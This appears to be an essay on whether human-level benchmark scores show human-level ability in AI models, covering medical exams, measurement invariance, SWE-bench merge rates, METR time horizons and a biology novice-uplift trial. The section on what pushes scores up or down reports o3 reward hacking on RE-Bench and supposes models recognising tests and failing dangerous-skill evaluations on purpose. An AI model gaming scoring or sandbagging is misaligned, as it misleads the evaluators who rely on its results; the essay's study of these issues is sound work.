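Even a test with sound questions and a careful human baseline measures only performance on its own tasks. People usually want to know about something broader, such as whether a model could advise patients or look after a company's software. To get from the score to the ability, they reason roughly like this:

1. People who pass this test have ability X.
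2. The model passes the test.
3. Therefore, the model has ability X.

A human-level score shows human-level ability only if the test is related to that ability in models in the same way as in people. This additional premise usually goes unstated. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A test's construct validity can be high for people but low for models.

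### The example of a licensing exam

A medical board can rely heavily on written questions because almost everyone who knows enough medicine to pass has spent years in medical school, where they also learned to examine patients. The exam therefore doesn't have to test every part of the job. A model, however, can learn the answers from text without ever having questioned a patient.

Some evidence links people's exam scores to their results on the job. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* cites a 2014 study of foreign-trained doctors working in the United States. Those with lower scores on the US licensing exam had higher mortality among their patients a decade later. But no exam could predict most of the variation in mortality. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, differences between physicians accounted for only 5%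 of the variation in hospital patients' risk of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%.

Test scores seem to predict practical performance much less well for models than for people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group did better.

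Much of the information got lost in conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the participant had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pick out many correct suggestions, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

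The researchers also tested the models on licensing exam questions about the same topics. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the models. A doctor is supposed to notice that a patient hasn't mentioned something important and ask about it, but the exam questions already contain the relevant facts.

The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at asking questions. It also had no group that consulted a doctor by text message, so it doesn't show how far the models fell short of doctors under the same conditions.

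### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the missing premise. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members of both groups who have the same underlying ability also have the same distribution of scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a simple model in which a person's score on an item, X, depends on an underlying trait, ξ:

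X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the score of someone whose trait level is zero, λ is how much the score rises with the trait, and ε is random noise. If α or λ differs between people and models, the same score can reflect different trait levels.

Suppose people's exam scores average 30 + 10 × clinical skill. Models have memorised more facts, so their scores average 70 + 5 × clinical skill. A score of 90 would then indicate a skill of 6 in a person but only 4 in a model. Nobody could discover this from the exam scores alone.

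Researchers can test for invariance by giving the same items to many people and many models and comparing α and λ between the two groups. Sühr and colleagues argue that without such a test, nobody should treat a model's score as a measurement of a human trait. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which might produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

This objection is strongest for traits such as personality and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. It matters less when the test consists of the work itself. If a company needs 500 invoices converted into a spreadsheet and a model converts them all correctly, the company doesn't need to know whether the model has the same underlying ability as a bookkeeper, unless it wants to predict how the model would do on other work.

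### Benchmarks that claim to be general

The problem is worse for broader claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general abilities. Its main cases are ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the nine short language tasks from 2018. The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Raji and colleagues think that a dataset can no more contain everything that "general" vision or language understanding involves than a museum can contain everything in the world.

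It is clear what belongs in a test of typing speed, but there is no agreed list of tasks for testing general language understanding, so the contents of such a test depend largely on what data researchers already have. Passing the human score on GLUE was good evidence that a model could do those nine tasks about as well as briefly trained crowd workers, but weak evidence that it understood language as well as they did. Raji and colleagues recommend narrower tests and other methods, such as deliberately searching for failures and studying a system's errors.

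A model that passes hundreds of varied tests is probably quite general, provided the tests require different abilities. If a hundred tests all supply the necessary facts in writing, passing them would be little evidence that a model can find out what it hasn't been told.

Andrew Bean, who led the medical study, also led a review of how well benchmarks support the claims that researchers make about them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly all of them had a weakness in at least one area:

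- 78% defined the ability they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 32% compared models with a human baseline.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately often, and the review's sample leaves out benchmarks that companies and nonprofits publish outside academic conferences. Still, the review suggests that half of the benchmarks were published without justifying the link between the score and the ability.

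The researchers turned their findings into an eight-part checklist and applied it to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear about the type of problem, but the difficulty mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic mistakes can hide good reasoning, so the creators gave their own model a calculator |
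| Choose representative tasks | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, because the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Models later did worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done by the creators |
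| Justify the link to the ability | Explains the improvement over older problem sets, but not the link to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that using the same scores to make claims about logical reasoning would need more support.

### Why a benchmark can rank models well and still mislead about people

Benchmarks with questionable absolute scores can still be useful for comparing models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the standard criticisms of benchmarks but points out that the models that did best on ImageNet also tended to do best on other sets of images. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which was as large as ImageNet but otherwise as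 different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order, although their accuracy did not carry over from one dataset to another.

A stable ranking of models doesn't show where people belong in it. Suppose three models and a group of people take two tests of the same ability.

| Test-taker | First test | Second test |
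|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% |
| Model C | 70% | 40% |
| People | 75% | 65% |

The models stay in the same order relative to each other, but people move from third place to first. This can easily happen because models learn in similar ways and have difficulty with similar tasks, while people differ from all of them.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests from scientists, shows a related problem with fixed standards. Three AI judges graded 1,602 runs and ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, but two of the judges gave two models an average of at least 8 on the grading scale, while the third gave no model an average that high. If experts' work deserved an 8, whether any model had reached expert level would depend on the judge.

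Hardt thinks that rankings of language models are less reliable than the old rankings of image classifiers. Developers train on different and mostly secret data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more for the test. One remedy is to give every model the same training for the test before scoring it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports the results for 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without this shared training, the average Kendall's tau correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of models. With it, the correlation rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. But a model's score after extra training reflects its potential, and someone who wants to use the model as it is may care more about its original score.

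Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. Hardt compares the process to an election in which each task is a voter, and notes that adding weak models to a benchmark can change how the strongest ones rank.

Recent results are mixed. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, although the 95% interval went down to 0.50. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found less encouraging results when it compared two benchmarks of how well agents speed up software. The benchmarks ranked the agents differently in 9 of 28 pairs. When the researchers applied one benchmark's scoring rule to the other's results, the number fell to 6, so part of the difference came from the scoring rather than the agents'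 work.

### What can push a score up or down

Problems during the test can also make a model's score overstate or understate its ability.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, raises scores. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, where agents can see how the scorer works, but in less than 1% of its runs on HCAST. A person METR hires for a day could cheat in the same way, but has more reason to worry about being caught. Evaluators who publish the raw pass rate without checking for reward hacking may therefore be comparing people who did the tasks honestly with a model that didn't.

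Weak elicitation usually lowers scores, which is why GPT-6 Astra solved more of the FrontierMath Erdős problems when it had more attempts and larger budgets. Uneven elicitation is a bigger problem for comparisons, for example if a company spends weeks tuning the instructions for its own model but runs a competitor's with default settings. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, since people often get a single attempt at an unfamiliar task.

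The choice of scaffold can raise or lower a score, and it changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A claim that a model performs at human level should therefore name the scaffold, which should preferably resemble the software in which people will use the model.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026) summarises a study of 36 capability evaluations and 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers want. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This finding doesn't show that the models changed their answers on the capability tests. But a model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could fail it on purpose, and one that recognised an ordinary exam might take more care than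 it would for a customer. People almost always know they are being tested, so human baselines probably reflect unusual care too.

### Whether maintainers would accept passing solutions

The best check on a score is to compare it with the outcome it is supposed to represent. A solution on SWE-bench Verified only has to pass automated tests, but in a real open-source project it also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the official code.

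For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and 47 of the original human solutions, without knowing which came from AI. The projects had merged all 47 human solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a percentage of that 68%.

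Suppose a model passes the automated tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers accept its solutions on 24%. Dividing 24 by 68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 35%. That is 25 points below the test score, close to the average gap of 24 points that METR found. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

Some solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other parts of the code, and some didn't fix the original problem. The problems became less serious in newer Claude models, and many of these models' rejected solutions worked but were badly written. METR also found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

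This does not necessarily mean that the models had only half the ability their scores suggested. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human solutions had already been through review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since then.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that the tests in these projects were written to check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works. METR's maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and would have accepted a failed solution to only one of them. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so this result is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

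A SWE-bench score is decent evidence that a model can change code so that specified tests pass, but it overestimates how often the code's maintainers would accept the model's first attempt.

### The dispute over METR's tasks

Witkin makes a similar criticism of METR's time horizons in *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the tasks are too artificial for the results to show much about real work. The tasks don't involve other people, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in environments that only the agent changes. METR's researchers rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

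He also doubts that the human times are accurate. Most tasks had only about three successful timings, and METR found the people mainly through its staff's professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If the human times are too long, the models' time horizons are too long as well.

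METR's hourly pay gave people a reason to work slowly, but its bonuses gave them a reason to work fast. The fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the task's average length in hours. Suppose a task takes four hours on average, the pay is $75 an hour, and three equally fast people complete it. Each has a one in three chance of a $300 bonus, worth $100 on average. Someone who spent an extra hour would earn another $75 but would lose most of that chance. The net effect on the times is therefore unclear.

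Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, replied to critics in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) and accepted many of the limitations. A 50% time horizon of four hours doesn't mean that an employer can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Horizons for visual computer use were also 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

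Kwa explains why realistic tasks are hard to make. If a program can grade a task, developers can train their models on similar tasks, so models tend to be unusually good at the kind of work that is easiest to put in a benchmark. To avoid overestimating the models' ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training.

He defends the trend more strongly than the individual horizons. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. Witkin doubts the trend as well as the individual horizons, because the errors may differ between short and long tasks.

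Much of the disagreement is about what the graph is meant to show. Witkin is right that it doesn't show that AI can do a software engineer's job for four hours at a time, and Kwa doesn't claim that it does. But Witkin goes too far when he says that METR's results tell us almost nothing. A model that passes much longer tasks than its predecessors did under the same conditions has improved at something, even if the axis labels are wrong by a factor of several.

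### Expert scores and novices in a laboratory

In biology, evaluators worry that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

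Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the knowledge in AI models helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

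The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. If an expert-level score had meant that the models could turn novices into experts, the group with models should have done far better.

The models may still have helped. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant, and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

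The main result is imprecise because the tasks were so hard for novices. Only 9 of the 153 participants finished the core sequence, so a floor effect could have hidden a modest benefit.

The participants' records suggest two reasons why the models' knowledge didn't help more. First, the models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in another task, which involved analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials. Second, some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

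Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people may have become better at using models, so the trial is weak evidence about how much models could help a novice today. There is still reason not to rely on the virology score alone, because it measures what a model can answer, and the danger also depends on what a person can do with the answers.

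### What evidence would justify the inference

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. To say that a model matches a particular group of people on particular tasks, the evaluator needs a representative sample of those tasks, similar conditions for the model and the people, and a check for reward hacking, but not a theory about underlying abilities.

A claim about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, requires evidence from several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard requirements. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a model's scores on four mathematics tests predict each other no better than they predict its score in French grammar,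 the tests may be measuring something more general, such as the size of the model.

To claim human-level ability, an evaluator also has to show that a given score means the same thing for people and models. For the licensing exam, the evaluator could have actors play patients who reveal important symptoms only when asked, and let doctors and models interview them by text. Suppose doctors who score 90% on the exam reach the right diagnosis for 80% of these patients. If models that score 90% on the exam also get about 80% right, the exam probably compares them fairly with doctors, at least for this kind of consultation. If they get only 45% right, the exam greatly overstates their ability relative to doctors'.

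Claims about jobs or dangers need evidence from the relevant setting, such as maintainers' decisions or novices' results in a laboratory. Collecting this evidence is expensive, but an evaluator doesn't have to do it for every model if a cheaper test reliably predicts the outcome. The evaluator would have to recheck the prediction from time to time, because training aimed at the cheaper test could make the prediction less reliable.
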